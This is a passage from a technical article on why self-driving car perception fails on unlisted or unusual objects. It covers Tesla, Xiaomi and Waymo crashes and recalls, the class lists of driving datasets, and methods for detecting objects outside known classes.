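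The NTSB likewise found that the Tesla's automation could not identify the crossing truck and that Tesla had not designed it to, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*. But the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. According to NHTSA, the truck should have been visible to the Tesla driver for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, the car covered about 230 metres in that time, so an attentive driver would probably have had room to brake.

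In March 2019, almost three years after Williston, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under another crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the car's warning and braking systems to activate for crossing traffic, a gap NHTSA had already described in the older 2016 cars. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) lists Williston and Delray Beach among four crashes involving partial automation that the agency investigated between 2016 and 2019. The NTSB found that all four drivers were distracted and not properly supervising the car.

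Another of the four involved an object that no vehicle detector would be expected to recognise. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was heading south on US 101 in Mountain View, California. It steered left into the gore, the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit ramp. At about 71 mph, it hit a crash attenuator, a crushable device that cushions impacts with the end of a concrete barrier. The attenuator was already damaged from an earlier crash. The driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of system limitations, and the driver failing to respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone.

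Autopilot had therefore already made one mistake, steering out of its lane, before the class list mattered. AEB could still have reduced the speed of the impact, but it never activated. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that the NTSB found Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance systems to detect an attenuator. The attenuator was missing from the target list altogether, whereas at Williston the list included trucks, but only when seen from behind.

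The NTSB responded to both kinds of gap by recommending that the government expand its tests of collision avoidance to common obstacles such as "traffic safety hardware, cross-traffic vehicle profiles" and other shapes found on highways, as quoted in a letter of reply from NHTSA (2020). Tesla later added a collision warning and avoidance feature called "Driveable Space", according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. The name suggests that the feature looks for the limits of the open road instead of relying on a list of targets, but it is little evidence of how well the feature would handle an attenuator.

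The Chinese carmaker Xiaomi has been unusually open about the limits of its AEB. In March 2025, one of its SU7 sedans was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, with highway assistance on, when it reached roadworks that closed its lane. According to the data Xiaomi released, the assistance system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at roughly 97 km/h, and three people died. Xiaomi then stated that the car's AEB did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks and animals, and that similar systems in the industry had much the same limits.

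The car's two functions thus had different lists. The highway assistance reacted to roadworks, but the AEB ignored several of the objects that usually mark them. Few drivers would guess that a car able to warn them of an obstacle may not make an emergency stop for it. A longer AEB list might not have prevented the crash, because only a few seconds passed between the warning and the impact, but it might have reduced the speed at which the car hit the barrier.

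### Familiar objects with a missed meaning

Waymo's 2026 recalls concern a problem that a longer list of objects would not solve. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and carried on. The defect is that on faster roads the software "may slow but not stop" for such water, even after detecting it.

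Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of floodwater, but the surface alone doesn't show how deep the water is. A puddle and a washed-out road can look alike, and stopping for every puddle on a fast road is also hazardous. Waymo doesn't say whether this is why it chose the rule. If it was, slowing down was a poor compromise, because the car lost time at puddles and still drove into a flood.

Waymo's immediate remedy was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when there was a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In the terms used for Tempe, this narrowed the operational design domain but did not yet change how the software responds to water. The remedy works as long as the forecast and the maps are right, but neither would show flooding from a burst water main. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

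Waymo has had more trouble with freeway roadworks. On one day in April 2026 and again eight days later, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, six times in all. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognize closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction.

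Traffic cones are among the most familiar road objects. The cars evidently drove between them, and the filing does not mention any collision with a cone. A system that treats each cone as a separate obstacle can allow this manoeuvre because the space between two cones is empty. Only the row as a whole shows that the lane is closed, so the software must interpret how the cones are arranged, even if it has a class for cones and a perfect map of free space.

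Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July, gives two explanations, joined by "and/or": the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning fault, because a car might have detected that the lane was closed and entered it anyway to avoid another hazard. The second would be a perception failure. Waymo had used the same wording in the version it filed on 17 June. Its safety committee had restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes, but the amended filing, written after every car had received the remedy, still does not specify whether one or both explanations apply.

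The remedy addressed both possibilities. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards, and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned roadworks and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

By autumn, Waymo's cars were again entering closed lanes, which were marked with cones as they had been in May. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, so the last three incidents came after a second attempted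 fix.

These incidents led to a new recall, 26E-086, which covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The summer recall had covered only the fifth. Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that both recognition and response failed. He attributes the words to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but cites the federal recall filing for them. At the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off all freeways.

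The DMV had already barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The regulator cited two incidents, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101, which the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and according to Rivers it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Each patrol car was an ordinary slow-moving vehicle, which a driver would normally be right to overtake, but a human driver would be expected to realise from how the patrol cars were moving that nobody should pass.

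Waymo filed another recall on the same day as 26E-086, for intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The software may have discarded the instruction once the officer was out of view, though the published account is too short to confirm this. That would be the opposite of the Cruise failure, in which the car relied for too long on its prediction for a hidden part of a bus.

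Waymo's December 2025 recall also involved timing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, but drove off while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

### The recalls beside the crash rate

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Rivers cites a figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Both figures come from Waymo, and both are compatible with its recall reports, because hardly any of the recalled faults had hurt anyone.

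| Recall | Systems recalled | Incidents described | Injuries reported | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup (24E-013) | 444 | 2 collisions | None | Prediction of its motion |
| Utility pole (24E-049) | 672 | 1 collision | None | Damage score, with a gap in the map |
| Chains and gates (25E-034) | 1,212 | 16 collisions | None | Detection or response |
| Flooded lanes (26E-026) | 3,791 | 1 car drove on into water | None | Response |
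| Closed freeway lanes (26E-035) | 3,871 | 13 entries | None | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E-086) | 4,488 | 11 entries | None | Recognition and response |

A count of injury crashes would leave out every incident in the table. The average is also a poor measure of how well the cars handle unusual objects, since such objects are involved in only a small share of crashes. Suppose that human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them involving an unusual object. An 82% reduction would leave Waymo with 18. If five of those involved unusual objects, Waymo would have five times as many of these crashes as human drivers, but still 82% fewer injury crashes overall. These numbers are invented, and the true ratio could just as well favour Waymo. To calculate it, someone would have to measure how often human drivers hit chains or enter closed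 lanes. Waymo discussed comparative risk with NHTSA during the inquiry into gates, but its filing includes no such comparison.

The lack of injuries does not prove that the faults were minor. Waymo had good reason to call the contact with the towed pickup low in severity, since it happened at low speed. Driving at speed through a lane where people are working is more dangerous, and whether anyone is standing there is partly luck. California's regulator banned the cars from freeways because of the danger to construction workers, without waiting for a collision.

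The injury rate also doesn't measure how closely errors within a fleet are connected. Every Waymo of a given generation runs much the same software, so a scene that causes an error in one car is likely to cause it in the next. Two cars hit the same pickup within minutes, and seven drove between cones on a single day. The fleet grew about tenfold between the recall over the pickup and the latest one over closed lanes. If each car drives as much as before and on similar roads, the fleet will now encounter a given rare situation about ten times as often.

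Because its cars share software, a company can also fix all of them within weeks. Waymo did this after the towed pickup, and the public record includes no further collision of that kind. It updated the software for closed lanes just as quickly, and every driverless Waymo had the new version by 29 June 2026, but cars still entered closed lanes in October.

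## How are class lists drawn up, and what do they leave out?

Robotaxi companies seldom publish the class lists their cars use, so the best public evidence comes from research datasets. These are driving recordings in which people have marked objects and given each one a class. A detector trained on a dataset learns only the classes its annotators used. Daimler, nuTonomy, Waymo and Argo AI each helped create one of the five datasets compared here, so the lists probably resemble those developers were using for their own cars.

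### Labelled, scored or ignored

Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded the KITTI dataset around Karlsruhe in 2011, according to their paper *Vision meets Robotics*. They sorted moving objects into eight classes: car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and "Misc", for things like trailers and Segways. KITTI's benchmark, a public contest that compares detectors on the same images, scores only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. In July 2012, according to KITTI's website, cvlibs, the team also marked regions with unlabelled objects as "don't care". Under the rules on the site's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* page, detections in these regions do not count as false alarms.

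Cityscapes consists of street photographs from 50 cities, mostly German, in which annotators gave each pixel a class. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defines 30 classes and uses 19 for scoring. It leaves out eight, including caravans, trailers and guard rails, because they are too rare. The other three are "void" classes for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. One of them, "dynamic", covers movable things such as bins, strollers, luggage and animals.

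Annotators labeled the nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, with 23 classes. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) reduced these to ten for the detection contest by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers were merged into one pedestrian class. Wheelchairs, strollers, personal mobility devices, animals, debris, ambulances and police cars were marked "void" and left out of the ten classes.

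Waymo's Open Dataset has a much shorter list for its boxes. py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, part of the documentation for a data-conversion library, lists vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign, plus a code for "unknown". Waymo (2022) later added labels for individual lidar points, using a list of 23 classes, because boxes can leave out important information.

Argo AI built *Argoverse 2* partly to fill such gaps. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) hand-picked crowded scenes with under-represented objects and labelled 30 classes, but scored only the 26 with at least 6,000 boxes each.

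| Dataset | Classes labelled | Classes scored | What happens to other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 8 | 3 | "Misc" label or "don't care" region |
| Cityscapes | 30 | 19 | Void pixels, which do not affect the score |
| nuScenes | 23 | 10 | Merged into a similar class, or void |
| Waymo Open (boxes) | 4 | 4 | Usually no box |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 | 26 | Label without a score, or no label |

A detector can therefore miss every wheelchair in nuScenes and every animal in Cityscapes without losing a point.

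An ignore label is still better than no label, because a region excluded from training doesn't teach the detector to treat a stroller there as background, though it doesn't teach the detector to find the stroller either. Cityscapes annotators also chose void when they could not tell what something was. The label therefore mixes objects missing from the list with objects that are hard to see, and researchers can't simply extract the missing ones to study them.

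### Why the lists stay short

In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the rarest, ambulances. Even a class that meets the minimum count may contain few distinct objects, because annotators label the same object again in every frame. Argoverse 2 has ten labelled frames a second in 15-second scenes, so one wheelchair can account for 150 boxes, and 40 wheelchairs could account for the minimum of 6,000. In nuScenes, with two labelled frames a second and 20-second scenes, 250 objects could account for 10,000 annotations.

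Labelling is also slow. Cordts and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half for each of their 5,000 detailed images, or over 7,500 hours in total. Annotators save time by leaving some objects unlabelled. nuScenes annotators did not mark individual bicycles in a rack, and Caesar and colleagues deleted all lidar points inside racks before training one of their detectors. Argoverse 2 annotators labelled objects only within five metres of the driveable area, so a person sitting on a porch has no label.

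Scoring rules give organisers another reason to drop rare classes. The overall score is usually a plain average over classes, so a class with only a few dozen test objects would count as much as cars. A handful of lucky detections in that class could then change the ranking. Removing it makes the comparison between detectors fairer, but also makes the benchmark a worse test of safety because detectors are no longer scored on those objects.

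Researchers who use a dataset may shorten its list further. *SalienDet* (2023) merged the emergency vehicles in nuScenes into "car" and dropped animals, because drivers rarely encounter them.

### What a class changes on the road

A path predictor can use an object's class to estimate its speed. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 m/s and moving bicycles 4 m/s, so over three seconds they travel about 4 and 12 metres respectively. If a list has no class for electric scooters and the detector labels a scooter rider as a pedestrian, a predictor that relies on the class will predict that the rider travels a third as far as a cyclist would. The rider's measured speed can correct this once the car has tracked the rider for a moment, but it can't help when the rider is stationary and about to set off.

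Some classes include an assumption about whether the object moves. The path-prediction dataset in Argoverse 2 has five classes of moving object and five of static object, and "riderless bicycle" is one of the static classes. That fits a bicycle chained to a railing but not one that somebody is pushing across the road.

A class can also determine who must give way. Drivers must make room for an ambulance but not a delivery van, and obey a police officer directing traffic but not a pedestrian waving at a friend. If a list merges these classes, the software needs some other way to recognise the siren or the gesture.

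Finally, the planner may use an object's class to estimate how much harm a collision would do, although a developer can estimate harm separately, as Waymo does with its damage score. If adults and children share a class, the planner can't use the class to decide to leave more room beside a child who might run into the road. Splitting the class improves the driving only if the planner then treats adults and children differently. Otherwise, it affects only the detector's training and statistics.

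### Falling back to a coarser class

Most of the contests use a flat list, in which each class is a separate alternative. A hierarchical list puts classes into groups, so a system unsure whether something is an adult or a child can still report a pedestrian. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) describes how a classifier can choose between a specific answer and a safer, more general one.

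For example, a small tree might have eight classes, split into two groups under "object". The pedestrian group contains adult, child, stroller and wheelchair user, and the vehicle group contains car, truck, bicycle and motorcycle. When a wheelchair user appears in poor light, the classifier gives these probabilities: adult 0.40, wheelchair user 0.30, stroller 0.15, child 0.07, and 0.08 for the four vehicle classes together. A flat classifier would output "adult", which is wrong.

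The probability of a group is the sum over its members, so "pedestrian" has 0.92 and "object" has 1. The method also measures how informative each answer is. Naming one class out of eight gives 3 bits of information, narrowing eight classes down to four gives 1 bit, and "object" gives none. The classifier picks the answer $v$ with the highest value of

$$(r_v + \lambda)\, p(v \mid x)$$

where $r_v$ is the information in bits, $p(v \mid x)$ is the probability, and $\lambda$ sets how much the system values being right over being specific.

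| Answer | Information | Probability | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3 bits | 0.40 | **1.20** | 1.60 | 9.20 |
| Pedestrian | 1 bit | 0.92 | 0.92 | **1.84** | 19.32 |
| Object | 0 bits | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | **20.00** |

With λ at 0, the classifier still outputs "adult". At 1 it outputs "pedestrian", which is correct, and at 20 it outputs "object", which is correct but nearly useless. Engineers tune λ on labelled examples until the share of correct outputs reaches a target.

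The fallback could work even if the list had no class for wheelchair users, as long as the classifier divided its probability among the other pedestrian classes. It offers less protection against a mattress, which belongs to neither group, because the classifier might still assign most of the probability to "car". The accuracy target also holds only on average, for objects like those in the labelled examples.

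The way engineers drew the groups determines how useful the coarse answer is. Everything in the pedestrian group above is fairly slow and easily hurt, so a planner can act on "pedestrian" alone. "Vehicle" is much less helpful, because it covers both a truck and a person on a bicycle.

Hierarchies can also improve training. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, trained detectors to give each object three labels, such as child, pedestrian and object. They scored each label separately, so a high score for "child" did not lower the score for "pedestrian". On nuScenes, this raised the average score over all classes from 39.2 to 40.4 out of 100. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), reports a rise from 44.0 to 47.0 on Argoverse 2. The detectors ignore the coarse labels after training, but a car could keep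 them as a fallback with little extra computation.

### Appearance, movement and vulnerability

Most classes describe what a thing looks like or what people call it, but Cordts and colleagues divided humans by how they move. A "person" relies mainly on their legs, while a "rider" relies on a device. Somebody pushing a bicycle is therefore a person, and so is somebody standing with both legs on the same side of one. Under these rules, Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, would clearly have been labelled a person.

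Yet the same definition puts wheelchair users in the same class as cyclists, skateboarders, people on horseback and the drivers of convertibles. All of them use a device, but a convertible travels at traffic speed and surrounds its driver with metal. A planner would need at least two facts about each person: how fast they can move or change direction, and how badly a collision would hurt them. A single label can convey both only if the list has a class for each combination. It may be simpler to record speed and vulnerability as separate attributes, which could also apply to an object with no specific class.

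### Objects made of several parts

A person pushing a bicycle is two objects that move together. If annotators draw one box around the pair, the detector must learn a shape that appears in few training examples. If they draw two boxes, the software detects a pedestrian and a riderless bicycle, and may predict that they will move apart.

Annotation rules for vehicles are no more uniform. Cityscapes labels a truck and its trailer as one object but a car and its trailer as two, and its benchmark doesn't score the car's trailer. A pickup on a tow truck could be labeled as part of the truck or as a separate vehicle. If it is part of the truck, its own orientation can't mislead the software, but it may stick out into the next lane, where a detector trained on ordinary trucks could miss it. If it is a separate vehicle, the software predicts its motion as if someone were driving it, which may be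 why Waymo's software mispredicted the motion of the towed pickup in Phoenix.

Annotators could also label the parts separately and record that they belong together, so that the planner could predict that they will move together. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, includes such relations in its concept for a common labelling format, using a pedestrian and a bicycle as the example. But Cruise's collision with the articulated bus shows the danger of trusting such a link over measured speed, so the planner needs to stop relying on the link when the parts no longer behave as expected.

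### What goes into "other"

A catch-all class lets a system report an object without naming it, but objects in the class may have little in common. KITTI's "Misc" class covers both a parked trailer and a moving Segway. py123d lists a single "other" class in Waymo's path-prediction data, beside vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, while Waymo's longer list for lidar points has "other vehicle", "other ground" and "undefined". A narrower label such as "other vehicle" is more useful because a planner can expect the object to follow the road, even if the system has not been trained to recognize street sweepers.

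Cityscapes sorts objects that fit none of its other classes into "dynamic" ones that can move, such as a bin or a dog, and "static" ones that can't, such as a mountain or the back of a sign. If Uber's software had made this distinction, it would have had no reason to assume that every "other" object would stay still. But the Cityscapes contest ignores both labels in scoring, so it gives researchers no incentive to build detectors that can tell them apart.

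A mixed class is not necessarily hard to learn. The nuScenes class for things that people push or pull includes shopping trolleys, luggage and bins. Ma and colleagues' best detector scored 57.2 on this class and 32.1 on children, whose shapes vary much less. But a detector trained on trolleys and bins will not necessarily put a mattress in the same class.

### How well detectors handle rare classes

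Engineers call the many rare classes in driving data the long tail. Ma and colleagues tested detectors on 18 of the nuScenes classes, including many that the official contest excludes, and later added detectors from 2026. Common classes have more than 50,000 annotations each, and rare ones fewer than 5,000. The study's measure, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of a class's objects with fewer false alarms.

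| Detector | Common classes | Medium | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar, 2021) | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| CCF (camera and lidar, 2026) | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| FOMO-3D (camera and lidar, 2025) | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| Ma and colleagues' best | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |
| The same, with perfect camera detections | 85.9 | 73.9 | 73.6 |

The four real detectors score within five points of one another on common classes, but on rare classes the best scores eight times as high as the worst. Most of the difference between them would not show up in a contest limited to common classes.

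The best method runs two detectors. One uses lidar, which locates objects precisely but shows a stroller as a few scattered points. The other uses camera images, in which a stroller is easier to recognise. The software projects the lidar boxes onto the image and pairs those that overlap with camera boxes. If the two detectors disagree about the class, it keeps the lidar's position and the camera's label. With perfect camera detections, the rare-class score rises to 73.6, so most of the shortfall comes from errors in the camera detections rather than from objects that lidar misses. The method also discards any camera detection without a lidar match, such as a car that is mostly hidden.

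The gap widens with distance. Within 30 metres, the method scored 90.2 on adults and 37.0 on children. Beyond 30 metres, it scored 63.9 on adults and 1.5 on children. Under Uber's braking limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 30 metres or more to stop, so it would seldom recognise a child as a child in time to stop.

However, a detector with a low score for "child" may still detect children but label them "adult", because detectors most often confuse a rare class with the most common one in its group. When Ma and colleagues stopped counting "child" labels on other pedestrians as false alarms, the score for "child" rose from 32.1 to 44.7. Forgiving "child" labels on objects outside the group as well added only 0.2. Some of the confusion may be an artefact of the scoring, since they matched labels to any object within two metres, and children and strollers are usually next to an adult.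 An "adult" label is nearly as good as "child" for deciding whether to brake, but worse for predicting whether someone will chase a ball into the road.

### Wheelchair users

The official nuScenes contest leaves out wheelchairs. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 photographs, has labels for wheelchairs, personal mobility devices and children, so researchers could use it to check whether detectors miss these people more often. Argoverse 2 does score wheelchairs, but Wilson and colleagues' first detector did poorly on them, and on strollers, dogs and scooters, despite what the team calls "significant amounts of training data". The wheelchair data might come from only a few dozen wheelchairs, so more data might still help.

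Training on more data can also make a system more confident in a wrong decision. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, has described testing self-driving cars in simulation with a scenario based on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. In the simulation, the cars ran the wheelchair user over at an intersection. The developers then trained the software on more examples of wheelchair users, but when Treviranus repeated the test, the cars ran the wheelchair user over again with greater confidence.

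This is an anecdote rather than a published experiment, but the mechanism is plausible. Most wheelchairs in the new examples probably moved forwards, so the software may have learned to recognise a wheelchair and expect it to go the way it faces, but this woman moved backwards. She would have been safer with a system that measured which way she was moving and gave less weight to what wheelchairs usually do. A system can therefore fail on an unusual member of a listed class, much as it fails on an object outside the list.

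### How long should a list be?

Each new class divides the training data more finely and gives the detector another way to be wrong. It can also require a new design. The original CenterPoint detector groups classes by shape, so it processes pedestrians and traffic cones together because both are tall and thin. That works badly for a class such as debris, which has no typical shape. Ma and colleagues gave each class its own small output layer on top of features that all classes share. With the same long list, the score for cars rose from 82.4 to 88.1 and the score for strollers from 0.1 to 4.3, so the old design had caused some of the loss in accuracy that seemed to come from the long list.

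A shortage of examples is harder to fix, though developers can use examples from other datasets. Drawing a flat box on a photograph is much cheaper than fitting a three-dimensional one to lidar points, so large collections of labelled photographs already exist. Adding photographs from such collections to the camera detector's training data raised the rare-class score from 16.9 to 23.5.

The case for a long class list is stronger for annotation than for the car's output, because engineers can merge two classes at any time but must pay someone to review the recordings again to split one. Ma and colleagues could measure how detectors handle children and strollers only because the nuScenes annotators had labelled them years earlier, for a contest that gave no credit for telling them apart. A developer can label in detail, have the car report the most specific class the evidence supports, and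 create a separate driving rule only where the planner needs one.

Even a very long class list leaves some objects out. Caesar and colleagues count 152 classes in Mapillary Vistas, a set of street photographs from around the world, but a truck can still drop an object that fits none of them.

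## Can a classifier tell that an object belongs to none of its classes?

A classifier can flag an object outside its classes, such as a fallen load, if it computes both a label and a score for how well the object fits any class. If the score is below a threshold, the software discards the label and reports the object as unknown. Current methods do this fairly well for objects that look like nothing in the training data, but much worse for objects that resemble a listed class. Extra data about the listed classes cannot fully fix this problem.

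### The cost of labelling empty space

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined the problem. A classifier turns each image into a list of measurements, called features, so each image is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A linear classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds draws a flat boundary through this space and labels everything on one side "dog". The training photographs of dogs fill only a small patch of that side. The rest is open space, where the classifier has no examples but would still label a raccoon "dog".

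Open-space risk is the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies in open space:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space that gets the label, and $S_O$ is a large ball containing both $O$ and the training examples. Suppose a classifier identifies vehicles by length alone. Its training vehicles measure 3 to 18 metres, and it labels anything over 2.5 metres a vehicle. If lengths above 20 metres count as open space and the scale runs to 100 metres, the risk is 80/97.5, or 0.82. Adding an upper limit of 22 metres for the label reduces the risk to 2/19.5, or 0.10. Scheirer and colleagues' method, the 1-vs-set machine, likewise adds a second boundary beyond the training examples.

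A classifier that accepts almost nothing has a low open-space risk but is useless. The formal problem is therefore to find the classifier that minimises

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$$

where $R_E$ measures errors on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets how much those errors count.

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a task is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

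A system that learns 20 classes, has to identify those 20 and meets 80 in testing has an openness of 0.37. If it meets 2,000, its openness is 0.86. The formula only counts classes, so 60 unknown kinds of van give the same openness as 60 unknown kinds of furniture, although the vans are far harder to reject.

### What the raw scores retain

The cheapest rejection methods need no retraining, because they reuse the raw scores, or logits, that a network computes for each class. One uses the highest softmax probability, usually called the network's confidence. A second uses the highest raw score. A third, from Liu and colleagues, uses a quantity they call energy:

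$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

The negative energy, $-E(x)$, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials that softmax divides by. A high value means that the object looks familiar.

Objects A and B are the van and the scaffolding poles from the earlier softmax example, which got the same probabilities from very different scores. Two more invented objects, C and D, help show how the methods differ. C is a person pushing a bicycle, and D is a builder's site cabin that looks like a large van.

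| Object | Vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist scores | Highest softmax | Highest raw score | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: van | 8, 6, 5 | 0.84 | 8 | 8.17 |
| B: scaffolding poles | −4, −6, −7 | 0.84 | −4 | −3.83 |
| C: person pushing a bicycle | 5, 8, 8 | 0.49 | 8 | 8.72 |
| D: site cabin | 9, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 9 | 9.00 |

The logarithm of the highest softmax value equals the highest raw score minus the negative energy. This is 8 − 8.17 for A and −4 − (−3.83) for B, which both equal −0.17. The highest softmax value therefore depends only on the difference between the two columns on the right, not on how high their values are. A threshold of 5 on either of those columns rejects the poles and keeps the van.

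A threshold of 0.6 on softmax misses the poles and, worse, rejects the person pushing the bicycle, who belongs to a listed class, because the network splits its probability between "pedestrian" and "cyclist". A low softmax value signals doubt about which class is right, not about whether any class is right. No column in the table flags the site cabin as outside the listed classes.

Energy works only if training gives listed objects a high total and leaves other objects with a low one. Liu and colleagues argue that the standard training loss tends to do this, though without guaranteeing it. In their 2020 tests, they set the threshold for each score so that a network trained on ten classes of small photographs accepted 95% of known images. With these thresholds, softmax let through 51% of unknown images on average, and energy let through 33%.

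The energy score doesn't always separate known from unknown images better than softmax. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) compared the two on a newer network using AUROC, the probability that a random known image is scored as more familiar than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5. Energy had a higher AUROC than softmax on a large set of varied photographs (0.90 versus 0.85), but a lower one on bird species (0.83 versus 0.85) and aircraft types (0.56 versus 0.65).

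### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network, the ReLU network, becomes more confident as inputs get stranger. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from these units divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a straight-line function of the input.

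When an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region, where the score of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$ for some fixed slope $s_k$ and constant $a_k$. If two classes have different slopes, the gap between their scores eventually grows linearly with $\alpha$. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$, and this probability approaches 1 as $\alpha$ increases further.

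The theorem holds for almost any direction, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. They acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to camera images, because it requires inputs of unlimited size and pixel values have a maximum. It also doesn't cover most vision transformers, a newer design whose units are smooth rather than piecewise linear. It is best read as proof that nothing in the architecture of a ReLU network lowers its confidence far from its training examples.

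Energy helps detect unfamiliar inputs only in some directions. If all the scores fall as $\alpha$ grows, the total falls too, and the input is flagged. If the leading score rises, the total rises with it, and energy rates the input as more familiar the further it gets from anything the network learned.

The radial basis function network, an older design, has low confidence on inputs far from its training examples. Each of its scores is a weighted sum of functions that peak at a training example and fall towards zero away from it. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero, and softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues could not guarantee this for ordinary neural networks. Instead, they trained networks on noise images as well as real ones and penalised confidence on the noise, including the most confident prediction they could find near each noise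 image. This lowered confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, while the error rate on the original task stayed similar.

### Distance from the known examples

If the final scores are unreliable far from the data, software can measure the distance itself. It usually does so with the features from the network's last layer before the class scores. The Mahalanobis method finds the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features normally vary. Its score for an input with features $e(x)$ is

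$$s(x) = -\min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

The matrix gives more weight to differences from the average in directions where known objects vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other with a standard deviation of 0.5. An object two units from the average along only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an object two units away along only the second has a squared distance of 16.

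The method assumes that the features of each class form a single oval cloud. Nearest-neighbour methods don't. They use the new object's distance to the closest training examples, or to the $k$-th closest. They can handle a class whose features form several clusters, such as trucks seen from the front and from the side, but the software has to store training features and search them for each new object.

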